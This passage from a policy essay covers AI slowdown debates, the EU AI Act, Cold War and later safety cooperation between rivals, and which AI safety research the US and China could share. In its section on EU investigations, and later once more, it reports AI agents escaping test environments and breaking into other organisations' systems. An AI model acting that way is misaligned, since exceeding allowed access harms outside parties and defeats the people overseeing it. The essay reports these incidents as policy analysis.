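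Bauschard doubts the military argument as well. A better model does not by itself produce drones, which also need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. Amodei would therefore have to show which advantage in AI leads to domination and how long it lasts. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report's warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. If so, the policy that gives safety researchers more time would also increase the risk of war. Amodei might reply that a Chinese lead would be even more dangerous, and testing AI models cannot settle that disagreement.

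Anthropic's earlier statements help answer the narrower question of whether it was sincere. In December 2025, nine months before the essay, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's support for chip controls therefore predated the essay and did not depend on the slowdown. A government could accept either the chip controls or the slowdown without accepting the other.

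The slowdown has also held back Anthropic itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company that only wanted to hurt competitors would have little reason to delay its own product. But the delays are short, and Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% on the news, so they do not prove that it would accept a large loss.

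### Trump's objection

President Trump distrusts AI regulation because, he says, a slowdown would destroy the American lead, whereas Chinese critics object that it would preserve that lead. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump was asked about slower development or tighter rules. He replied that the United States was leading China and that whoever wins the AI race "wins", as Chen reports from Reuters. He favoured unspecified "guardrails" and dismissed the warnings as the work of "very negative forces". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

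Trump has a point that delays add up. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next. If each wait delayed the next model by a full 60 days, and Chinese companies never slowed down, an eight-month lead would disappear after four models. The real loss would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models while they waited. But nobody can say in advance how much smaller, and Congress might find a waiting period easier to pass than to repeal.

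The objection is much weaker against rules that cause little delay, such as letting outside evaluators into a company. Even the Trump administration has supported some of these. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Beating China also does not protect Americans from an accident with an American model.

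Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down and later make up the lost time because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. His case is weaker without export controls, so he also considers what would happen if they failed. The argument is awkward for anyone who wants China to join in, because the most reassuring answer to Trump is that China lacks the chips to take advantage of an American slowdown, and that answer confirms what Chinese critics already suspect.

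### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any provider whose AI reaches users in the EU, wherever the company is based. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, health care and employment. Developers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, must document how the models work, summarise their training data and respect EU copyright law. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act treats the model as a possible systemic risk and places further duties on its developer.

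Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that American firms bear most of the Act's burden and that China benefits. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. Of the 12 developers that have probably passed the threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. The Act also bases its fines on a company's worldwide revenue from all its products. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine of 7% would be $19.7 billion, more than the roughly $13 billion a year it expected from AI.

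That maximum applies to banned uses of AI. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the limit is 3%, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. This is still a large sum, but regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a fine based only on European AI sales might not deter a company of Microsoft's size.

The market shares do not show that the law treats American companies worse. If American chatbots have 95% of the traffic, about 95% of the burden of any chatbot rule will fall on them, however fair the rule is. A Chinese company avoids this burden mainly because it has few European customers, and it would take on the same duties if it won more. Nagrath could have made a stronger point about open-weight models. The Act exempts many of their developers from some of the paperwork, which helps the Chinese companies that release such models, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic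 risk.

When American officials or companies complain about EU digital laws, the European Commission usually replies that the laws apply to every company in the EU market regardless of nationality, and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate that market. The history of the AI Act supports the first claim. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the Act's binding duties for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly because they feared the duties would hurt their own developers. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years. European firms are unlikely to have lobbied so hard against a law designed to protect them. The Act may even burden small European firms more than it burdens Microsoft, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed.

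American suspicion still has some basis. Aaronson quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, as saying in 2020 that "European data will be used for European companies in priority". He was talking about data policy, and the AI Act contains no such preference, but remarks like this make it harder for the EU to present its digital laws as neutral.

The Act also has influence where it has no legal force. Nearly half the companies that cite it when describing how they govern AI have no legal duty to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). Some may find it simpler to use one set of rules everywhere, or expect their own governments to copy the Act. This is better evidence of a rule spreading abroad than Wong and Fedasiuk offer for TC260-003.

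### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

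The choice of two American companies will strengthen complaints of bias, but there is an obvious safety reason for it, since the companies themselves reported the break-ins. Anthropic said in September that it had found four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. To show bias, a critic would need to find a European or Chinese developer that had a similar record and that the Commission had left alone.

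The Commission's legal position is less secure. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could be investigating a real danger under a law that does not apply to it. An investigation could also make companies less willing to report incidents if they see competitors punished for doing so. The Commission could reduce that risk by being more lenient with companies that report promptly.

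### The American trade investigation

A fine under the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act, prompted the trade investigation that Trump announced on 24 July 2026. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that stops the largest online platforms from using their position to favour their own services. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that Trump objected to billions of dollars in European fines on American technology companies and accused the EU of "robbing" them.

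American critics often conflate the EU's AI Act with its Digital Markets Act. Wong and Fedasiuk cite Apple's decision to delay several AI features in Europe as a preview of how foreign AI regulation could hurt American firms, but Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act. Whether Apple must open its phones to competitors is a different question from whether OpenAI can keep its agents inside a test environment, and the EU could be wrong about one and right about the other. If Washington offered to drop the trade investigation in return for weaker AI rules, or Brussels offered weaker AI rules to avoid tariffs, the AI Act would become a bargaining chip in a dispute about online platforms.

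## When have rival states cooperated on safety?

An accident in a rival country can be as dangerous as an attack by it, so governments sometimes help countries they are also trying to deter. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union an idea for keeping its nuclear weapons under control, and the two navies agreed on rules to stop their ships from colliding. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether governments give or refuse this kind of help depends largely on how complicated the safety technology is.

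### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to keep it from arming until someone enters the right code. It guards against thieves, rogue officers and allied pilots acting without orders. American interest grew after December 1960, when members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO forces.

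That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech that the administration meant the Soviets to hear. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed as many Americans as an authorised one, and could have started a war neither government wanted. The locks do not make a weapon more powerful or accurate, so describing them seemed to reveal little of military use. Sharing the idea still carried some risk, because a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely and keep more of them ready to fire.

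The early locks were simple enough for a speech to convey the main idea. Later ones limited the number of wrong guesses and could disable the weapon after too many. Designers also buried them deep in the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them. Ding argues that complex safety technologies like these are harder to transfer. Engineers learn much of what they know by practice and cannot write it all down, so the two sides' experts have to work together for a long time. That contact can expose secrets, since explaining why nobody can bypass a lock means explaining how the warhead arms. The receiving country also worries that a foreign lock might contain a hidden switch.

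His comparisons include China in the 1990s and Pakistan around 2000. The United States refused to help either country with these locks. Russia after the Cold War is a useful fourth case.

| Country | Relations with the United States | Nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Hostile | Yes, once the treaty existed | Simple locks | Shared the idea |
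| China, 1990s | Mixed | Yes | Complex locks | Refused |
| Pakistan, around 2000 | Mixed, then a partner against terrorism | No | Complex locks | Refused, but paid for simpler security measures |
| Russia, 1990s | Fairly friendly | Yes | Complex warhead security | Cooperated widely |

One rival explanation is domestic politics, because a president who helps an adversary with its nuclear weapons invites political attack at home. If so, the Soviet Union should have been the least likely to receive help, yet it received the idea for the locks within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis. Another explanation is the risk of encouraging proliferation. This fits Pakistan but not China, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries outside the recognised five to make nuclear weapons, and China was one of the five. American lawyers worried that supplying locks to Pakistan would break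 the treaty.

The Russian case suggests that enough contact between scientists can overcome the obstacle of complexity. American and Russian weapons scientists had built close working relationships by the mid-1990s, and in December 1994 their governments signed an agreement to exchange information on warhead safety and security. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from the locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

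Ding's explanation is persuasive, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of everything else that changed between 1962 and 2000. Complexity also raises the political risk, because years of visits between weapons laboratories give critics in Congress far more to investigate than a few paragraphs in a lawyer's speech. The Soviet success was also modest. Moscow already kept its warheads under tight central control and later built its own locks, so it is hard to say how much difference the American idea made.

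### Incidents at sea

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were bumping into each other and aircraft were making mock attacks on ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. On 25 May 1972 the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the agreement's main rules. Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, and crews must not shine lights at the other side's bridges. Spy ships must keep a safe distance, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals exchange information about incidents, and officers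 meet once a year to review them. In 1973 the governments added a ban on mock attacks against civilian ships.

The agreement does not limit either fleet's size or weapons. It also sets no fixed minimum distance between ships or aircraft, which the Soviets wanted but the US Navy refused. The Soviets settled for general rules of conduct on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. It was still unresolved 45 years later, as Moss noted in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

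The Soviet Union ignored the American offer for more than two years before changing its mind. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* concludes that fear of escalation was probably the most important reason for the change. Pilots in the 1950s had flown under the constant direction of ground controllers, but ships met in crowded waters where one collision could draw in others nearby. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for command. Soviet spy ships had also begun to work off the American coast, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ones were near Russia, so both navies wanted to be able to keep spying without being rammed.

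The annual US-Soviet review of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the Americans counted eight violations of the agreement around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship they had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, dissuaded him. Cifrino argued that a postponement could let the Soviets claim the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the Americans could use the review to seek redress for the violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings, which rather hurt their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded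 Afghanistan.

Hospitality became more modest in the early 1980s, when delegations received what Winkler calls "saltines and seltzer." The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but the 1981 group saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. Washington postponed the 1985 review from May to November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. The navies met again in 2016, despite having stopped regular communication after Russia annexed Crimea, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). However, Moss mentions gaps of several years, and the pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records talks in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

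A higher-level military channel between the two countries also exists to prevent misunderstandings, but it did worse. It lapsed in the autumn of 2021, and the two governments agreed to restore it only in February 2026 (gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026)).

Discretion probably helped the naval talks last. Naval officers ran the agreement instead of career diplomats (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018), and some of them might have to follow its rules at sea. The US Navy stamped papers for the reviews to restrict them to American and Soviet readers, Winkler writes in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. At one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules, and promised to punish him. He would have found that much harder if the Americans had already released a film of the flight.

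John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement cannot explain all of the decline, because incidents had also fallen sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before it existed, and then risen again. Lehman's specific examples are better evidence that the agreement worked. When a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. After the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, the Americans changed the approach.

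### Why similar rules work less well with China

The United States and China signed their own maritime safety agreement in 1998. Many of its provisions, including confidential annual talks, came from the 1972 agreement, and the two defence ministries added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. China has nonetheless broken off military contacts repeatedly, usually over Taiwan. It cancelled the maritime talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed in Hawaii in April 2024 (Defense News, 2024).

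Winkler suggests that the form of the agreements with China is partly to blame. They are between defence ministries, which carry less weight in the Chinese system, whereas Warner and Gorshkov signed on behalf of their governments. He recommends that the two presidents sign a new agreement.

A more senior signatory would not change what each side wants, however. According to *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, China harassed American surveillance ships and aircraft near its coast to discourage their missions by making them riskier. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more". A government that uses the danger of a collision to pressure a rival has less reason to remove that danger. By 1970, the Soviets no longer saw enough advantage in doing this. China's navy has since begun to operate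 much farther from home, which may give Beijing more to gain from common rules.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that law-enforcement vessels and civilian boats, such as fishing trawlers, carry out most of the harassment. Rules that bind only navies would not cover these vessels.

Russia has similar agreements with many NATO members, and its agreement with Norway shows that a neighbour can keep such contacts separate from a wider conflict. Norway strengthened the agreement in 2021 because both countries were increasing their military activity in the far north (Defense News (2021)). Norway gives Ukraine weapons and money, but its military commander in the north still meets the regional head of the Russian border service every year to discuss sea rescue and fishery inspections. According to ArcticToday's *Big smiles when FSB Major General Andrei Kudimov came to talk cooperation*,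 the Norwegians did not tell the press about one recent meeting. Russia also joined an online exercise in March 2024 that simulated an oil spill off Norway, and the organisers accepted its offer of help (The Japan Times (2024)).

In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said that the Danish government had declined to discuss an incidents-at-sea agreement with Russia. The embassy said that a Danish helicopter had come within 10 metres of a Russian warship in June, and that another Russian ship had fired two warning flares towards a helicopter in September. This is only Russia's account, carried by its government newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. An agreement might reduce the danger, but the embassy also used the refusal to present Russia as the peaceful side, so the offer had some propaganda value whether or not Denmark accepted it.

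### Rescue satellites

Cospas-Sarsat is a satellite system that finds ships, aircraft and hikers in distress. The United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union agreed to develop it in 1979. The Soviets launched the first satellite in June 1982, and that September it helped rescuers find three survivors of a light-aircraft crash in the mountains of western Canada.

The original method uses the same effect that makes a passing siren drop in pitch. As a satellite approaches an emergency beacon, it receives the signal at a slightly higher frequency than the beacon sends, and the frequency falls as the satellite moves away. A ground station calculates the beacon's position from the timing and steepness of this change, then passes it to the rescue service responsible for that area. Modern beacons also transmit an identity code and often their own satellite-navigation position.

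The partners therefore exchange little beyond distress alerts, satellite orbits and the technical specifications that let one country's receiver understand another country's beacon. Each country builds and launches its own equipment. An American engineer needs to know what signal a Soviet satellite will send to the ground, but not how the Soviets built the satellite or the rocket. Ding's theory would predict an easy partnership, because a published specification gives each side nearly everything it needs to cooperate.

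Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were terrible during the early years. The United States let their general agreement on space cooperation lapse in 1982, after the Polish government imposed martial law, but the rescue project continued. The four governments made it permanent by treaty in 1988. Russia later took over the Soviet role and remained a partner after it invaded Ukraine. More than 40 countries and organisations now take part, including China, and the system has helped rescue well over 50,000 people.

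A government would gain very little by leaving. Its own sailors and pilots carry the beacons, and a satellite cannot easily help only one country's citizens, since a Russian ship may sink near Canada and a Canadian aircraft may crash in Siberia. The alerts also have no obvious military use beyond rescue.

### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 damaged the nuclear industry far beyond the Soviet Union. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy closed its reactors, though none shared Chernobyl's design. Operators in rival countries could see that an accident at another operator's plant might put them out of business.

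Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Its members are the companies and organisations that run nuclear power plants, including nearly all of the world's commercial operators, but not governments. Members report equipment failures and near misses, and the association circulates the lessons. It also organises peer reviews, in which engineers from other plants watch a plant's staff work for about two weeks and then tell its managers what is being done badly.

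WANO does not publish the reviews, so an operator can admit to a problem such as a drowsy control-room crew without giving evidence to regulators, competitors or anti-nuclear campaigners. Confidentiality also means the public cannot check whether a badly run plant has improved. WANO's work excludes nuclear weapons. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, and WANO afterwards reviewed plants more often and paid more attention to severe accidents and plant design.

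The association survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and has kept both Russian and Western members since 2022. Its regional structure helps, because an operator can work mainly through the centre in Paris or Atlanta and have little to do with the one in Moscow. But an association of operators has no power over military action. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and the IAEA, which answers to governments, has stationed inspectors there since that September.

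### Investigating air accidents

Aviation has a firmer legal basis for sharing information. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind the aircraft noise limits in the hushkit dispute, sets out how countries investigate air accidents. The annex applies to ICAO's 193 members, though a country may notify ICAO that its own practice differs. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, and police and courts must keep any inquiry into blame separate.

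The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer. These representatives can visit the wreckage, study the flight recorders and suggest lines of inquiry. The annex restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements so that crews will speak freely. The lead country should send the others a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final report within a year if possible. If it needs longer, it should make a public statement on each anniversary.

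The system works badly when a government caused the deaths. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, Moscow secretly recovered the flight recorders and did not hand over the tapes for more than nine years.

On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737-800 flown by China Eastern Airlines dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Although relations with the United States were poor and the pandemic had almost closed China's borders, China let in a team from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with advisers from Boeing, the engine maker and the Federal Aviation Administration. American specialists in Washington also helped recover data from the flight recorders. Thousands of similar aircraft were in service, so both governments needed to know quickly whether this one had a defect.

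China finished a preliminary report within the 30 days but published only a summary, which named no cause. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials believed the flight data showed someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into the dive. China gave no cause in its public statements in 2023 and 2024, though in the second it said investigators had found no fault with the aircraft before take-off. On the third anniversary, in 2025, China issued no public statement and had still not published a final report.

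American investigators therefore got the data they needed to look for a fault in the aircraft, but airlines elsewhere got no official account to learn from. If a pilot crashed the plane deliberately, the useful lessons would concern mental health and access to the cockpit, not Boeing's engineering. Embarrassment at home is a more likely explanation for the silence than rivalry with the United States, since the Chinese state owns the airline and China had already shared the recorders with the Americans. Annex 13 gave other countries a right to take part in the investigation, but it gave nobody the power to make China publish an official account.

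### The nuclear security centre near Beijing

Cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear scientists began in the 1970s. Agnew, the physicist who had helped to promote nuclear locks, visited China in 1980 after leaving Los Alamos and became the first Westerner to see its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology and took home pieces of rock for his former colleagues. Yanliang Pan, a nuclear policy researcher, writes that what the Americans learned about the site's rock and tunnels later helped them estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely. This supports Ding's argument that contact between experts can reveal secrets, though in this case the United States learned China's.

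In 1995 American and Chinese weapons laboratories set up a formal exchange. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, report that the first substantial joint project demonstrated, at a civilian site in China, how to guard and track nuclear material. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China was using the exchange to spy. Independent nuclear experts disputed the allegation, but the Chinese laboratories suspended direct contact with the American ones, and the exchange ended.

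Civilian work continued on a smaller scale, including protection against radioactive attacks at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security centre near Beijing, with laboratories, training facilities and equipment for testing ways to detect and protect nuclear material. It opened in 2016. Both governments wanted to secure nuclear material, since terrorists who stole it in either country could use it against the other.

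The wider relationship then deteriorated. In 2016 the United States indicted China General Nuclear, a state-owned company, for illegally obtaining American nuclear know-how. In 2018 it heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft and the danger that the technology would help the Chinese military. The military danger was partly plausible, because the company was developing floating reactors that American officials thought the Chinese navy might find useful. Governments can stop a reactor sale and still discuss how to guard plutonium, but according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security as well.

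Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. From 2014 to 2020 Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts on dirty bombs, smuggling and North Korea. The organisers largely avoided arguments over stolen technology by working on threats and what a security system should achieve, leaving each country to build its own equipment. The pandemic stopped the programme. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an expert dialogue at the centre. Participants discussed AI in nuclear security, regulation of small reactors and how to strengthen international norms against attacks on nuclear plants.

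The failure is not complete. The centre remains, and the Chinese technical agency that runs it still welcomes American visitors. Diplomats call meetings like the one in July "track two" because participants do not negotiate for their governments. Participants can maintain relationships and test ideas, but they cannot open a storage site to inspection or promise to report a theft. Thorpe, writing for NTI, considers these meetings valuable when any official meeting may become a contest over another issue.

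Hecker thinks Americans have forgotten what the earlier cooperation achieved. He credits it with helping China develop modern nuclear regulation and protect its nuclear material better, and he rejects the idea that China built its arsenal mainly by stealing American secrets. He led Los Alamos during the 1990s exchange, so he is defending his own work, but Pan's history supports much of his account. Chinese specialists spent months or years training with American regulators in the late 1980s, then went home to senior posts and applied what they had learned, a benefit that has outlasted the official programmes.

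### What helped cooperation to last

Cooperation has lasted best where an accident would hurt both sides. American and Soviet admirals both feared a collision that might start a war, and nuclear operators all feared another Chernobyl. Well-written rules are much less effective where one government finds the danger useful, as China apparently has near its coast.

Cooperation is also easier when the parties can exchange something useful without exposing much else. A distress signal reveals a position, and a report of a failed pump reveals little about national power. Sharing information about warhead security exposes far more. Annex 13 falls between these cases because investigators see sensitive engineering, but only for one accident and under rules that all the countries accepted beforehand.

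Cooperation also depends on what a state would lose by stopping. Cifrino saw that if the Americans skipped the 1980 naval review, they would lose their chance to complain about the *Harlan County*. A country that left Cospas-Sarsat would risk its own citizens' lives. A government that suspends talks on guarding nuclear material, however, can show its anger at once and will probably notice no harm for years, because thefts are rare. Cooperation to prevent rare disasters is therefore especially easy to sacrifice, even when the disaster would be terrible.

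Confidential meetings between specialists have a mixed record. They let a Soviet admiral admit a fault and let plant managers accept criticism. But Beijing cancelled its maritime talks with the United States, which were also confidential, annual and run by military officers.

All these conclusions rest on a selected sample, because people remember and study the arrangements that lasted. The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories would have looked promising in 1998, a year before it collapsed. In his 2018 article, Moss listed the Open Skies Treaty among the success stories of military cooperation. The treaty let Russia and Western countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

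## What AI safety work can the United States and China share?

AI safety research is harder for rivals to share than a distress signal, because it often reveals more. A method that makes a model follow instructions safely may also make it a better product, and a test of whether AI could attack a power grid may require detailed knowledge of the grid. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of research would expose each country to the least danger.

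Governments coordinate when they pursue an agreed goal separately and collaborate when they work on it together. Two governments can coordinate by adopting the same rule for reporting accidents, without giving each other access to their models.

### The four risks

Joint safety research risks advancing AI capabilities generally. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can make the model both safer and more useful. A country might want to keep such gains to itself, and if the gains are in a dangerous skill, it might be better if nobody made them.

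Cooperation may also help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its work, which mainly worries whichever country is ahead. The weaker partner might apply the results to its own strategic projects, or learn from the experts and equipment it encounters.

Some projects would expose sensitive information about things other than AI. For example, to estimate how much damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak, and a rival could use that information to plan an attack.

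Finally, a hostile partner could plant a backdoor in jointly written software, or use shared computers for something other than safety research.

### Which areas are most suitable

Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in four areas. The first, verification, means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

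| Area | Advancing AI generally | Helping the rival more | Exposing sensitive information | Opening for a hostile participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms a known claim | Avoidable in the same way | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the subject carefully | No access to AI systems, but a country may steer the rules in its favour |
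| Infrastructure | Possible, though the effect may be small | Less likely, since both countries can use the system and watch it | Possible if it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse computers or tamper with software |
| Evaluations | Little direct effect | Testing techniques can improve a model's performance | Likely for cyberattack tests, unlikely for tests of bias | Joint tests may require access to the models |

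They judge verification and protocols more suitable for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Shared computers are a problem because the same machines can run a safety experiment or train a dangerous model. Evaluations are difficult to share because they rely on techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" once raised its scores on many tasks. A laboratory that shares its best method for drawing out a model's hacking skills is also sharing a way to use them, and a hostile developer could use the test scores to see whether its own model was improving.

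Verification can avoid much of this because the partners can agree in advance what an inspector may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, surveillance aircraft carried only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. AI inspectors might similarly confirm how much computing power a data centre contains without seeing what it is running, although they could still notice how the building is guarded. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the checking software in public and paying people who find faults, to make it harder for a partner to hide a flaw in it.

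But verification is far from ready. In 2025 they called methods for checking the use of computing power nascent, and said mathematical methods for proving a system safe were inadequate for language models. The United States and China also have no agreement limiting AI, so inspectors would not yet have any limits to verify. Joint research would therefore prepare for a possible later agreement, and is worth doing early if the methods take years to develop.

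Protocols are closer to practical use. Officials could agree on what counts as an AI incident, when a model is too dangerous to release, or how companies should protect model weights from theft. They would mostly write down what both sides already know.

Yet protocols are also where governments could most easily weaponise a safety standard. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that countries and companies use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. For example, they say the WTO's preference for international standards helps China justify imposing telecommunications standards on foreign companies when those standards came largely from Chinese organisations. They add that such misuse by Chinese participants is more the exception than the rule. They also suggest writing protocols in terms of outcomes, which would make them performance standards.

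The four-risk analysis deliberately leaves the benefits of cooperation for later research. Those benefits affect what is worth sharing, because the safest subject to share may be the least useful. American and Chinese testers could compare how often their models give biased answers without revealing any secrets, but that would do nothing about GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. Tests of cyberattack skills would be more valuable, though they are among the hardest to share.

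### RAND's narrower proposal

In a January 2025 commentary, RAND was more cautious, suggesting that the United States discuss risk-management protocols and incident reporting with China but avoid technical cooperation. That approach would exclude much of the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues favour.

RAND's main concern was that safety research would strengthen China. A test of a model's cyberattack skills can help developers train those skills into it. Research into how models work internally, which aims to make them easier to check, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. Such designs are especially useful to developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese developers are under American export controls.

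Better safety could also encourage riskier use. RAND compared safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may lead a driver to go faster. If a military AI system became slightly more reliable, China might use it in a role where a rare failure could start a crisis. This argument also applies to the American armed forces. RAND conceded that even some non-technical talks could encourage riskier use.

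Chinese researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these methods eventually, so withholding them only delays their discovery. RAND accepted this but replied that a lead of just months could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument is stronger in late 2026 than when RAND made it, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

The United States might learn more from China about incident reporting than China would learn from it. All three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea. Chinese regulators could explain what companies report, what they leave out, and whether the reports are useful, without either country having to share a model.

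### Whether such talks are too thin to matter

One objection is that talks limited to what both sides already know will change very little. If each government writes down its existing practice and calls the result a common protocol, no developer has to behave differently. Officials may then cite the talks when asked why they have done nothing about a dangerous model.

RAND answered that even meetings that only repeat points of agreement can build relationships that help later, just as earlier contact between experts had helped when the United States shared its ideas about nuclear locks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for making a habit of talking before an emergency. Both arguments are reasonable, but they could justify almost any meeting, even one with little substance.

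Incident reporting is easier to defend, because a warning can be useful on the day it arrives. Suppose an American AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face in July got into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking. If an American official could quickly tell them which model was responsible, which computers it was using and how to block it, that would reduce both the damage and the risk of retaliation. The information would not help China build a better model.

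However, governments have less incentive to send such a warning than it might seem. The sender admits a failure at one of its leading companies, and the other government may publicise the failure or exploit the weakness before anyone has fixed it. The recipient also has to believe the incident was an accident, since a country carrying out a deliberate attack could send the same message. A channel therefore needs clear rules about what to report and how each side may use the report.

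### The talks planned for 2026

American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials planned more rounds, but the Trump administration did not hold its first AI dialogue with China until September 2026.

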